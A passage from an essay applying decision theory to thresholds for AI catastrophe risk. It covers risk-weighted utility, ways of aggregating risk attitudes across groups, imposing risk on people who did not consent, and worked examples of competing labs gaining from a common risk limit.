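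In the AI project, the consequence can be strange. Suppose a company squares probabilities and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4%, just under its threshold of 0.5%. It is offered a free test that has a 40% chance of clearing the project completely and a 60% chance of raising the estimate to about 0.67%, in which case the company would stop. The company values going ahead without the test at about 0.20. Taking the test gives it a 40% chance of +1 and a 60% chance of 0, with no chance of catastrophe, but it values that at only 0.16. So it turns the test down, preferring a small chance of catastrophe to none, because its risk function shrinks a 40% chance of success to 16%. A risk-neutral company would lose nothing by taking the test.

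A cautious board that had this pointed out to it might well decide that this was not the kind of caution it had in mind, although none of this proves that the company is irrational. Nobody could make a similar argument against a simple taste, such as a dislike of coriander.

### The long run and a catastrophe that ends it

The most familiar argument for maximizing expected value relies on repetition. Over many independent gambles, the average result tends towards the expected value, so someone who always takes the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly do better in the end than someone who keeps giving up expected value to avoid risk.

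Buchak accepts this reasoning for poker, where a player's gains on some hands can offset her losses on others. She rejects it for choices that people make only once, such as whom to marry. Carroll pointed out that it can fail even within poker. A player who loses all her chips in a tournament is eliminated, so the play with the best average return on each hand may not give her the best chance of winning.

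An AI catastrophe would be more like the tournament. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, each project has an expected utility of +0.5. Suppose the company carries out 1,000 of them, one after another. If each catastrophe reduced utility by 99 but let the series continue, the company could expect a total of about +500, and the chance of finishing below zero would be under 2%. That chance would be smaller in a longer series.

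Now suppose that the first catastrophe ends the series. The chance that it comes in the first 99 projects, before enough have succeeded to make up for it, is about 39%. Planning more projects does not reduce that chance, because the series would end before reaching them. The chance of completing all 1,000 without a catastrophe is about 0.7%.

The expected total is still positive in this version, at about +99, so an expected-utility maximiser would go ahead each time. But the argument was meant to persuade people who don't already accept expected utility, on the grounds that they would almost certainly come out ahead, and that is no longer true when a catastrophe ends the series. A defender of expected utility could count the value of the lost later projects as part of the catastrophe's harm, which would lower the threshold, but the extra caution would then come from the stakes.

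The argument still works for setbacks that a company can recover from, such as a failed product or a delayed release. A company that spends heavily to avoid every such setback will very probably end up worse off by its own measure. So a company may have good reason to be nearly risk-neutral about its ordinary business without having the same reason to be risk-neutral about catastrophe.

### No option is really certain

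Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, challenge Buchak's theory on the Allais choices, which seemed to be its best evidence. Someone who accepts the sure million still doesn't know how her life will go, since her health or her other plans may fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an outcome, strictly speaking, has to describe the decision-maker's entire world, although authors often leave out whatever the decision won't change.

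Leaving out background risks matters more in Buchak's theory than in expected utility theory. The weight she gives an outcome depends on how it ranks among everything else that might happen, so background risks can change the weights. Thoma and Weisberg note that she acknowledges this. When they replaced each prize in Allais's choices with a bell-shaped spread of possible results, the risk-averse model in her book became risk-seeking under one natural way of setting up the problem. Buchak offered two replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and Thoma and Weisberg raised technical and philosophical problems with both in *No escape from Allais* (2019). If Thoma and Weisberg are right, Buchak's theory may not explain the cautious choices that made it attractive, though this wouldn't show that caution is irrational.

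Background risk can also move a safety threshold. In the example, refusing the AI project was worth 0 because it ruled out catastrophe. Suppose instead that, whatever the company does, there is a 10% chance of an equally bad catastrophe from some other source. When refusal was safe, an actor that applies Prelec's curve to the loss, with *k* = 99, refused any risk above about 0.003%. Now it accepts risks up to about 1.1%, much like a risk-neutral actor. It was so strict before because it gave great weight to the step from no risk to a little, and now neither option is free of risk.

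A company that squares probabilities has a threshold of 0.5% with or without the background risk. So the objection applies mainly to attitudes that become very steep near certainty. An actor with such an attitude can be wrong about its own threshold if it has compared the project with a safe world that isn't available. Evidence about the background risk could correct that mistake.

### Risk attitudes as desires about chances

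Buchak's claim that a risk attitude isn't a desire is also disputed. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) apply her own test, on which a desire is an attitude that people try to make the world fit. A man who values each extra dollar equally, but prefers $5 for certain to a gamble worth $5 on average, turns down bets and hedges the risks he already has. He is trying to make the world fit his attitude, so the attitude looks like a desire.

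In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, people can care about how chances are distributed, so they assign value to a half chance of $100 as well as to the $100 itself. On the orthodox view, the half chance must be worth exactly half as much as the money (if winning nothing is worth 0). This amounts to a rule that nobody should care what the chance of something was once they know whether it happened. Stefánsson and Bradley think this rule goes beyond consistency, because it makes a claim about what is worth caring about. They therefore permit a wide range of risk attitudes, as Buchak does.

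Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also covers dislike of unknown odds. If one coin is known to be fair and another has either two heads or two tails, most people are equally confident that each will land heads, but they would pay more to bet on the fair one. Buchak's theory gives the two bets the same value. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the fair coin guarantees a 50% chance of winning, while the other coin gives a chance of either 100% or zero. Someone who values each extra bit of chance less than the last will prefer the fair coin.

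If risk attitudes are desires, people may have different attitudes to risk for different goods. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who maximises his average winnings in the casino but is extremely averse to risks with his health. Likewise, a company's willingness to take risks with new products is poor evidence of its attitude to the risk of helping someone make a pathogen.

Stefánsson and Bradley don't discuss whether such desires are open to criticism, but they probably are. A desire can rest on a false belief, as when an actor is strict only because it thinks refusing a project would remove all risk. A desire can also work against something the person wants more. The company that turned down the free test, for example, wanted above all to avoid catastrophe, but its attitude to risk led it to accept a chance of one.

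The sceptic can reply that criticism must stop somewhere. Two people may still want their chances spread differently across possible outcomes, even after each has corrected her false beliefs and noticed conflicts among her own aims. That seems right, but it means we can attribute the difference to taste only after arguing about it, so the sceptic can't use taste as a reason not to argue.

### Whether discussion changes risk attitudes

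Even if philosophers can criticise risk attitudes, people may not change theirs in response. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, studied how discussion affects people's choices. They put 156 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam into groups of three. The students first chose alone between pairs of lotteries. Then 21 groups chose by majority and 18 by unanimity, with discussion allowed, while the students in 13 control groups kept choosing alone. Finally, everyone chose alone again. Each student played out one choice for real money.

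Some pairs had a correct answer that was hard to see:

| | €35 | €30 | €10 | €5 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lottery | 20% | 5% | – | 15% | 60% |
| Better lottery | 25% | – | 10% | 5% | 60% |

The better lottery turns the €30 into €35 and most of the €5 prizes into €10. Someone who looks at the amounts and ignores the chances can easily miss this. Students in the majority groups chose correctly 43% of the time at first, 64% as groups, and 62% when they chose alone again. The control groups improved too, from 43% to 56%, apparently through practice. The additional gains came from the nearly 40% of groups in which someone gave the decisive argument.

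The other pairs were small versions of Allais's choices. Baillon and colleagues call these "judgmental" tasks and class them with matters of personal taste, because nobody can objectively show that one option is correct. Discussion had almost no lasting effect on these choices. In one version, the chances of winning in the second choice were a quarter of those in the first, and students who violated expected utility usually chose the safe lottery first and the risky one second. In the majority groups, this pattern rose from 39% of answers to 56% when the groups voted, then fell back to 43% when the students chose alone.

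The researchers attribute the temporary rise mainly to how votes are counted. To show how this can happen, they invent a population in which 30% of people always choose the safe lottery, 30% always choose the risky one, and 40% choose safe first and risky second. Most of these people satisfy expected utility, but if they form random groups of three and vote on each choice, about 57% of the groups will violate it. So a board's apparent attitude to risk can differ from that of most of its members.

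The experiment shows that a short conversation among students doesn't shift their Allais choices, but it falls well short of showing that reasons can't. Argument changed minds where there was a right answer and hardly changed them about risk, which appears to support the sceptic. But the researchers classed the Allais choices as judgemental before they ran the experiment, so the label isn't a finding. The students were also playing for small sums, and the group sessions lasted only about seven minutes longer than the control sessions. Nobody taught the students the sure-thing principle or showed them how violating it can leave them worse off.

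The choices were also less orderly than we would expect from a settled taste. In another version, close to Allais's original, only 5% of the students' first answers followed the familiar pattern and 45% showed the reverse. Earlier findings on how groups differ from individuals are also mixed. According to Baillon and colleagues, two studies found groups more risk-seeking, one found them more risk-averse, and another closer to risk-neutral.

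Even in a single experiment, people can look bold at some odds and cautious at others. Stefánsson and Bradley cite results from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how much cash people thought a chance of winning $100 was worth. The median answer was $14 for a 5% chance, well above the average winnings of $5, and $78 for a 95% chance, well below the average of $95. But a single curve shaped like Prelec's could produce both results, so the answers don't show that attitudes are unstable.

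### From taste to no agreement

If Buchak is right and both companies' attitudes are rationally permissible, the sceptic is partly right, because nobody can prove that either company must adopt the other's attitude. But people don't decide whether to like coriander, whereas Buchak describes a risk attitude as something each person has to set by thinking about how she wants to live. A board can discuss its attitude in this way and change its mind for reasons, even if those reasons wouldn't compel another board to do the same.

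Recognising that a difference in risk attitudes is permissible can also make it easier to talk. Buchak told Carroll that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who disagreed about restaurants often accused each other of having terrible values, such as wanting grandparents to die or not caring about friendship or jobs. She thinks both sides cared about grandparents, friendship and jobs, but one gave more weight to the worst scenarios. This was her impression, and many of those people probably also disagreed about how dangerous restaurants were. She left open what rules a society should make when attitudes differ, but her theory doesn't rule out ones that everyone has reason to accept.

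Unstable risk attitudes would weaken the sceptic's argument further, because it assumes that actors' attitudes are definite enough to give them different thresholds. If a company's limit changes with how the odds are presented, or with its board's voting rule, the company has no settled taste to obstruct reasoning. The same instability would make agreements fragile, since a company could sincerely accept a limit this year and reject it the next. But that is a reason to make a limit binding while the parties still accept it.

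If risk attitudes are open to criticism, the third premise is false as a general claim, because reasoning can settle some of the differences. How many it can settle depends on how extreme the attitudes are. Reasoning can help a lot with an actor that refuses a risk of one in 20,000 only because it has forgotten that the world is already dangerous, but much less with two companies that have understood every argument here and still have the risk functions √*x* and *x*⁵. With *k* = 99, they would still disagree about any project with a chance of catastrophe between about 0.2% and 2%, and they could not use decision theory to determine which of them was right.

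## Combining risk attitudes, and whose count when others bear the risk

Two companies with the risk functions √*x* and *x*⁵ might stop trying to persuade each other and compromise instead. Mogensen describes Pettigrew's proposal that a group adopt a weighted average of its members' risk functions, with more weight for the more cautious members. With *k* = 99 and equal weights, the two companies' threshold is about 0.37%. If the cautious company gets three-quarters of the weight, the threshold falls to about 0.26%.

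Even equal weights favour the cautious company, giving a threshold below 1.1%, the midpoint between the two companies' own thresholds of 0.2% and 2%. This is because most of the average function's steepness near certainty comes from the cautious company's function, *x*⁵.

A group attitude to risk is easy to calculate, but it is harder to make the group's choices reflect its members' preferences. Economists usually start from the Pareto principle, under which the group should prefer one option to another if every member does. Groups often cannot meet even this seemingly modest requirement when their members differ.

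### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what the Pareto principle implies when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose that each member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group obeys the Pareto principle. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, possibly with a constant added:

*u*(group) = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*

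None of the weights is negative, and at least one is above zero. The theorem assumes expected utility, so it represents a member's caution by the shape of that member's utility function. Adding up the utilities therefore combines the members' risk attitudes and their stakes in one step.

Suppose two companies both value success at +1 and doing nothing at 0, but the first values catastrophe at −99 and the second at −999. With equal weights, the group's value for catastrophe is −549, and its threshold is a one in 550 chance of catastrophe, or about 0.18%. If the first company gets nine times the weight of the second, the group's value is −189 and its threshold is about 0.53%. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights are right. Someone still has to decide whether a gain of +1 to one company matters as much as a gain of +1 to the other.

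The theorem doesn't cover companies with curved risk functions, because they don't maximise expected utility. Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that it also fails if the members disagree about the probabilities. The AI sceptics and the concerned experts still disagreed widely after eight weeks of discussion, so shared probabilities are a strong assumption for AI.

### When beliefs and values both differ

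An example shows what goes wrong. A prize will go to either Ann or Ben, depending on whether a new AI model passes a safety test. Ann is 75% sure the model will pass, and Ben is 75% sure it will fail. They can arrange for Ann to win if it passes and Ben if it fails, or the other way round. Both prefer the first arrangement, because each then expects to win.

A group that cares equally about Ann and Ben has no reason to prefer either arrangement, whatever it believes about the test, because exactly one of them will win. If the organiser charges each of them a small fee for the first arrangement, Ann and Ben still want it, but together they are certain to end up worse off than under the second. The group then can't follow both their unanimous preference and the sum of their utilities.

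This example is simplified from one in Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014). *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* uses it to explain a theorem that the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s. If a group maximises expected utility and obeys the Pareto principle, it must have the same beliefs as every member whose utility counts. When members disagree about the probabilities, the group must therefore give no weight to some members' utility. The theorem assumes that each member cares about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent. Rival companies with separate profits easily meet that condition.

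Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, had reached a similar result from different requirements. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group also had to adopt any belief that all its members shared, and its choices had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option would suit everyone better. The only procedures that meet all these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the group takes its probabilities from one member.

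### When people dislike unknown odds

Agreeing on the evidence would not solve the problem if the members also dislike unknown odds. Suppose Ann and Ben now agree that the model's chance of passing is between 25% and 75%, and each judges an option by its worst case. Whichever test result wins Ann the prize, she and Ben each treat the test as a 25% chance of winning, so both would rather toss a fair coin. A group that cares equally about them is again indifferent, because one of them wins either way, so it would not pay even a small fee for the coin. If Ann wins when the model passes, she wants the coin because she fears that the model is likely to fail, and Ben wants it because he fears that the model is likely to pass.

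Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud proved a general result of this kind in 2008. According to Danan and colleagues, it covers two widely used models of how people treat unknown odds. If at least two members count, the group can satisfy the Pareto principle only if all of those members maximise ordinary expected utility, so one ambiguity-averse member among them makes this impossible.

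This is a problem for AI, where much of what looks like risk aversion is probably a dislike of unknown odds. Regulators could accept the same range of probabilities for a catastrophe and still be unable to combine their attitudes into one that respects every preference they all share.

### Treating risk attitudes as tastes

Mongin's theorem concerns differing beliefs, and Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud's concerns unknown odds. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, removes both complications. In his model, society and every individual accept the same probabilities and maximise expected utility. He also requires society to satisfy the Pareto principle for risky options and to become more risk-averse if every individual does.

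Together they lead to a form of dictatorship. As long as each person's ranking of sure outcomes stays the same, society's ranking of risky options must match one particular person's, however much everyone's risk attitudes change. If people's rankings of sure outcomes change, someone else may become the dictator.

Under Harsanyi's theorem, society adds up utilities whose shapes reflect people's risk attitudes. Suppose society gives two people equal weight and both are risk-neutral, so that their utilities equal the money they receive. Society then prefers giving one of them $100 and the other nothing to giving them $36 each, because 100 is more than 72. Now suppose both become risk-averse, and their utilities become the square roots of the amounts they receive. The first option then has a total utility of 10 and the second 12, so society reverses its ranking, although neither option involves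 any risk.

The reversal can even lead society to take a risk it used to refuse, even though its members have become more cautious. For example, a gamble might have a 90% chance of giving both people $36 and a 10% chance of giving them nothing. When they were risk-neutral, the gamble scored 64.8 against 100 for the unequal option, so society refused it. Now it scores 10.8 against 10, so society accepts it.

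Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the dictatorship. Society can let people's risk attitudes affect how it ranks outcomes that involve no risk, which means giving up the second requirement. Or it can give up the Pareto principle for risky options, and with it the presumption that risk attitudes are a "matter of taste" for which each person is responsible. He also suggests that the problem may come partly from requiring society to maximise expected utility, which ties its attitude to risk to its attitude to inequality.

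A sceptic who calls risk attitudes tastes is right that combining them is difficult, but Hayashi's theorem assumes that people can gain at one another's expense. If everyone shares the same three outcomes, as in the +1, 0 and −99 example, they all rank success above doing nothing and doing nothing above catastrophe. A weighted sum keeps that ranking and makes the group more cautious when its members become more cautious, without a dictator. Combining attitudes becomes difficult again when some people collect the profits and others bear most of the danger. Hayashi notes that his argument still applies when people share some goods, provided at least one good is private.

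### What each way out gives up

Most economists who want to avoid these impossibility results weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply it only to options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group can then average both its members' utilities and their beliefs.

| Way out | What the group gives up | What it can then do |
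|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues | The Pareto principle for options that depend on disputed probabilities | Average utilities and average probabilities |
| Dietrich | The Pareto principle whenever members disagree about any probability | Average utilities and take a geometric average of probabilities |
| Danan and colleagues, main version | The Pareto principle where a member's preference depends on which of several plausible probabilities is right | Use probabilities that every member who counts finds plausible, if there are any |
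| Danan and colleagues, weaker version | As above, and also the Pareto principle where members value the outcomes differently | Use probabilities that lie between those of its members |
| Hayashi, first option | The rule that society becomes more risk-averse when its members do | Add up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem |
| Hayashi, second option | The Pareto principle for risky options | Set a social risk attitude without deferring to everyone's own |

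When a board averages its members' beliefs, the result of a safety test can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on the test. Suppose one member puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10% and another at 50%. They agree that a safe model would certainly pass the test and that a dangerous one would pass half the time. The model passes. If the board averages the two beliefs first, it starts at 30% and ends at about 17.6%. If the members update their own beliefs first, they reach 5.3% and 33.3%, which average to 19.3%. A board that had promised to resume work below 18% could therefore justify either resuming or waiting.

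Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this inconsistency by using geometric averages. In the example, both orders then give about 14.3%. A group can therefore commit itself in advance to how a test result will change its mind. The theorem doesn't show that 14.3% is correct, and the board would still have to choose how much weight each member gets.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin argued that a group is sometimes right to go against something all its members want, because they may want it for reasons that cannot all be true.

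Suppose two rival companies are considering an agreement that the first to reach a capability threshold must stop and let the other catch up. Each company is 80% sure that its rival will get there first. A company would lose 3 if it were stopped and gain 1 if its rival were stopped. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 from the agreement, so both sign.

A company gains from this limit only if its rival is more than 75% likely to arrive first, and that can't be true of both. Whichever arrives first, the companies lose a combined 2. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, describes two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident, and Dietrich works through a similar example of two gentlemen who both want a duel because each is sure he would win.

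The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a much more favourable view of agreements without shared reasons. In what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, people settle on a result or a modest rule and leave open the deeper principles that might justify it. For example, two people may agree to protect a rare plant, one out of a duty to nature and the other in the hope that it will yield a medicine. Sunstein considers such agreements an achievement because they let people with very different principles live under the same rules.

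Both verdicts can be right, because they suit different cases. We could have a duty to nature and the plant could also contain a medicine, but the two companies' forecasts can't both be right. A useful test is whether each party would still sign if it shared the other's view of the facts. Danan and colleagues apply this test to a country considering a plan to protect its fish stocks from warmer seas. Its technology sector expects little warming but wants to sell the equipment. Its fishing sector expects a lot of warming and wants to save the fish, but it would stop supporting the plan if it shared the technology sector's forecast.

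Two companies can both pass the test even if they want the same limit for different reasons, such as one fearing engineered pandemics and the other fearing loss of control of AI. Companies that differ only in their attitudes to risk can also pass, because they already agree on the facts. In a mixed case, one company refuses a project because it puts the risk at 2% with *k* = 99, and another refuses because it puts the risk at 0.2% with *k* = 999. The first would change its mind if it accepted the second's estimate, but the second would become more opposed if it accepted the first's.

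Mongin objects to treating unanimity as proof that an option is good for the group. The two rivals' limit may still be a good one, since the calculation left out everyone else it might protect. But the agreement would be fragile, because the company that reached the limit first would discover its mistake just when it had to stop, and would then have a strong reason to leave.

### Choosing for people who did not consent

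Most people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in setting the thresholds. Pettigrew's *What we together risk* asks how someone should choose for others whose attitudes to risk differ.

Pettigrew imagines that he and Alex, the less cautious of the two, had roped themselves together in the mist, with Alex in front and unable to consult him. He thinks Alex should have turned back, and that he should have done the same if their positions and attitudes to risk had been reversed. He contrasts this with a time when he preferred to stay in Bristol and his partner preferred to gamble on a move to Paris. If his partner had needed to decide for both of them at short notice, Pettigrew thinks either city would have been acceptable.

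He suggests that the cases differ because carrying on up the mountain risked harm, while Paris risked disappointment at worst. Perhaps nobody should expose another person to a risk of harm which that person would refuse. This rule only works if harm means falling below some fixed level of well-being, because a dull year in Paris would count as harm if the word just meant ending up worse off.

This explanation gives the most cautious person a veto, which seems wrong in a large group. In Pettigrew's community of five million, half a million people would refuse the risk of a nuclear accident, but he thinks it would still be acceptable to build the plants. He can't think of another case in which a lack of consent blocks an action until enough people favour it, so he leaves the question open.

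An AI catastrophe would be a harm by any definition, and it could put everyone alive at risk. If the most cautious person had a veto, a single maximinimizer, who judges each option by its worst possible outcome, could reduce the threshold to zero. If the number of objectors matters instead, someone has to decide how many are enough. It is also unclear which option is harmless. Coal plants injure people too, and stopping an AI project could delay a treatment that would have saved lives.

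### Caution as the default

Mogensen quotes Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of one person. The chooser should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude "within reason".

Buchak supports this, as Mogensen recounts, with the case of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks a helper who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She extends this reasoning to decisions that mainly affect future people, whose attitudes nobody can know, and concludes that such decisions should be very cautious.

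The strictness of this default depends on which attitudes to risk count as reasonable. Buchak's rough limit, a fivefold concern for the worse half of the possible consequences, barely constrains attitudes to unlikely disasters. A regulator who adopted the default would therefore have to decide how much caution about such disasters is reasonable.

Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, questions the default to caution. Buchak holds that people could reasonably complain if someone chose too boldly for them, but not if someone chose too cautiously, as long as the caution was within reason. Thoma points out that this difference needs a justification. Buchak later offered the justification that choosing for someone is like dividing goods among her possible future selves, so the chooser should give priority to the self who would be worst off. But this argument seems to call for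 caution even when the person is known to be bold, whereas Buchak's rule is to use the person's own attitude in that case.

Thoma reports an argument by the philosopher Lisa Hecht that it can be right to gamble on behalf of people who lack a minimally decent life, if the gamble might give them one. Someone with an incurable disease could fairly complain about a threshold that prevented the development of a likely cure. Another philosopher, Julian Jonker, concludes instead that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason to be cautious when their attitudes to risk are unknown.

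### A developer's claim to use its own attitude

If risk attitudes are tastes, as the sceptic holds, a company that exposes other people to risk can't justify setting the threshold by its own attitude just because nobody can prove that attitude mistaken. Nobody can prove the other people's attitudes mistaken either. The company's argument would be fair if it bore the whole risk, but since it doesn't, it needs some other reason to put its own attitude first.

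Mogensen also argues that paternalism is even harder to justify when a chooser overrules a person's attitude to risk while accepting that it is just as reasonable as his own. People who overrule someone for her own good usually claim to know better, but this chooser can't make that claim.

The strength of the public's claim depends on what kind of taste a risk attitude is. Thoma returns to the patient who would give up two years of life to avoid a 10% chance of losing eighteen. Suppose a doctor takes the gamble for him and he loses no years. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the patient has still lost something, because he valued safer chances for their own sake. The usual reasons for deferring to what people value then apply to their risk attitudes too. On Buchak's theory, a risk attitude is a way of pursuing what one wants, and this patient got everything he wanted, so Thoma thinks the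 case for deferring to his risk attitude is unclear.

Thoma compares the second possibility to a shopper who habitually takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for him would not have to do the same. If risk attitudes were like this, the public could not insist that its own attitude be followed. But the company's attitude would be just as arbitrary, and a regulator could override it without wronging anyone. Thoma also considers that a risk attitude might be part of a person's character, or a considered decision about how to live, and so might deserve more respect than a habit.

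A company could instead say that the choice belongs to whoever will be responsible for the result. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends something like this for people who choose more cautiously for others than those others would for themselves. Such people may feel that they couldn't accept being responsible for a disaster. Thoma replies that if the attitude to risk is up to the chooser, it's unclear why the chooser may be more cautious than the others but not bolder. The argument also fits an AI company badly, because Bovens is thinking of someone who acts purely for another person's sake, whereas a company expects to profit from the risk.

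This argument doesn't show that thresholds should be strict, since a regulator that stops a project most people would accept is also imposing an attitude to risk on them. Thoma says that a stand-in, such as a next of kin, may owe more deference than a policymaker whose decisions were never up to individual members of the public. But the argument does imply that a company can't excuse itself from considering what other people would accept by calling attitudes to risk a matter of "taste".

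### Risks that each person could accept

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some, such as Johann Frick, ask whether each person could accept the gamble as it looks to them beforehand. Others ask whether the resulting outcomes could be justified to everyone. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe might pass the first test if each person also expects a large benefit, but the second would be much harder to pass because the catastrophe would have to be justified to its victims.

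Even the first version is hard to apply if everyone may use their own attitude to risk. Thoma reports that Tobey Scharding considers this unworkable and would instead allow a public risk if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it. Buchak's restriction to reasonable attitudes would also address the problem by stopping a maximinimizer from vetoing everything.

Using an average risk attitude can lead to a result that nobody finds acceptable. Mogensen gives a case with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both square probabilities when valuing a gamble. They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Each values the coin toss at a quarter of 11, or 2.75, so both refuse it. But a planner who applied their shared risk attitude to total welfare would toss the coin, because the total is then certain to be 11 rather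 than 10.

In the same way, an AI authority could maximise total benefit using the public's average risk attitude and approve a project that every member of the public would refuse. Pettigrew's proposal for groups allows this. He replies that the chooser has to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, because morality and the evidence settle the values and the probabilities. Mogensen answers with another case, in which two people share a risk function and prefer the same option, but total welfare is the same whichever option the chooser takes. The chooser could defend either option by citing the shared risk function, or any other, so citing one does not justify to these two people the option that neither prefers.

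Mogensen argues that someone who cares about respecting people's attitudes to risk should start from how each person sees the gamble and only then combine the results. He doesn't claim that the coin toss is wrong. A utilitarian has good reason to make it.

### People who may never exist

Evaluating a gamble from each person's point of view stops working when the decision affects who will exist. To calculate what a gamble is worth to Afryea, we need her welfare in every possible outcome. If a catastrophe would prevent her from being born, she has no level of welfare in that outcome, and Mogensen concludes that the gamble has no risk-weighted value for her. Human extinction would prevent every future generation from being born, so we can't easily use Buchak's default to decide how much risk of extinction to accept on their behalf.

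Some philosophers give people who never exist a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, since a person who never exists has no height or weight either. Another approach calculates the gamble's value to the members of each possible population, assuming that population exists, and then applies a risk function to the populations' totals. Mogensen shows that this can penalise an option for adding a happy person. His example has three equally likely outcomes, and everyone squares probabilities. Adding someone with a life worth living to one outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers the option's score from 6.67 to 4.55, because two outcomes now contain the same population and the method merges them.

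A simpler approach is to respect the risk attitudes only of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen considers this perfectly reasonable, but it makes risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future. Future generations could still matter a great deal to a threshold for AI, because their loss would make a catastrophe worse. The calculation would include that loss in *k*, without any guess about how cautious those generations would be.

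Assuming that future people are cautious doesn't reliably favour human survival. Pettigrew has argued that if we maximise total welfare with a very cautious risk function, we may have to prefer voluntary extinction, because survival risks a terrible future. Mogensen reports that Pettigrew offers this conclusion as a reason to distrust this kind of argument. It would also be hasty to conclude that future generations would have wanted whichever AI policy sounds careful.

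### Asking people what risk they would tolerate

A company or government can defer to the risk attitudes of people alive now only if it knows what those attitudes are, and guessing is unlikely to be enough. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with the choices they made on others' behalf. It also found that people were not consistently more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves.

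A government could ask the public for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. But these thresholds would reflect what people stand to gain or lose as well as their attitudes to risk. Asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is, or how worried they are about one, would reveal less about the risk they would tolerate.

Such a question would therefore have to specify what the project offers, what counts as a catastrophe and what happens if nobody goes ahead. Without that last detail, many people might answer "zero" because they assume refusing is perfectly safe. Respondents would also need help with the numbers, because their answers could change a lot depending on how the survey presents small probabilities.

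Even good answers could be combined in different ways. Suppose five people would accept risks of up to 0%, 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is about 2.2%, which four of the five would refuse. The median is 0.1%, which two would refuse. Averaging their risk functions would give a third result, as it did for the two companies, and could bring the threshold to zero if the most cautious person refuses any risk. A government that promised to follow the public's average attitude would need to say which average it meant before seeing the results.

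## Why actors who differ can still gain from a common limit

Companies can adopt a common limit without first combining their attitudes to risk. Each one only has to prefer the limit to its no-agreement outcome, which is what it expects to happen without a common limit. If a company's rivals will carry on building, that outcome isn't the safe world worth 0. The company can therefore gain by accepting a limit far from the one it would have chosen.

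### Three labs in a race

Suppose three labs are racing to build similar AI systems, and each runs a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm all of them equally. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. The labs are considering a rule capping each lab's risk at 1%, which would lower that chance to about 3.0%.

As before, success is worth +1 and a catastrophe −99. Suppose also that the limit is expensive, because slower work halves the benefit and makes success worth only +0.5. Each option is then worth −99 + *r*(chance of no catastrophe) × (99 + benefit), where *r* is the lab's risk function:

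| Lab | Value of the race | Value of the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, *r*(*x*) = *x*² | −20.7 | −5.3 |
| Neutral, *r*(*x*) = *x* | −10.5 | −2.5 |
| Bold, *r*(*x*) = √*x* | −4.9 | −1.0 |

All three labs prefer the limit to the race, though they would prefer even more that nobody built the systems, an outcome they value at 0. Even a lab that counted only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe would agree to the limit. If it were risk-neutral, it would value the race at about −0.26 and the limit at about +0.19.

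Suppose a neutral lab believes every risk is a hundred times smaller, so that each lab runs a 0.04% risk in the race and 0.01% under the limit. It values the race at 0.88 and the limit at 0.47, so it refuses to sign. It has the same attitude to risk as the other neutral lab, but it thinks the limit would give up half the benefit to prevent a very unlikely disaster.

A neutral lab would refuse once it believed the risks were more than about 18 times smaller than the others thought. The bold lab would refuse at about 9 times and the cautious one at about 36. These attitudes to risk therefore change the point of refusal by a factor of four, whereas the AI sceptics and the concerned experts differed in their estimates of the risk by a factor of more than 160. In cases like this, disagreement about the facts is the more serious obstacle.

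Extreme attitudes to risk can also prevent agreement. A lab with accurate beliefs would still refuse the limit if it gave catastrophe less than about an eighteenth of its proper weight. An actor that judges options only by their worst outcome would be indifferent between the options, because the worst outcome of both is a catastrophe.

The numbers in this example, including the 4% risk and the halving of AI's benefits, are made up. The example shows that labs with quite different attitudes to risk can all gain from the same limit, but whether real labs would gain also depends on their beliefs and stakes.

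### When the boldest actor decides for everyone

Without a common limit, the actor most willing to go ahead can in effect set the threshold for everyone. Suppose the three labs agree that a project has a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, and any of them could carry it out. The cautious and neutral labs refuse, but the bold lab, whose threshold is 2%, goes ahead and exposes all three to the risk.

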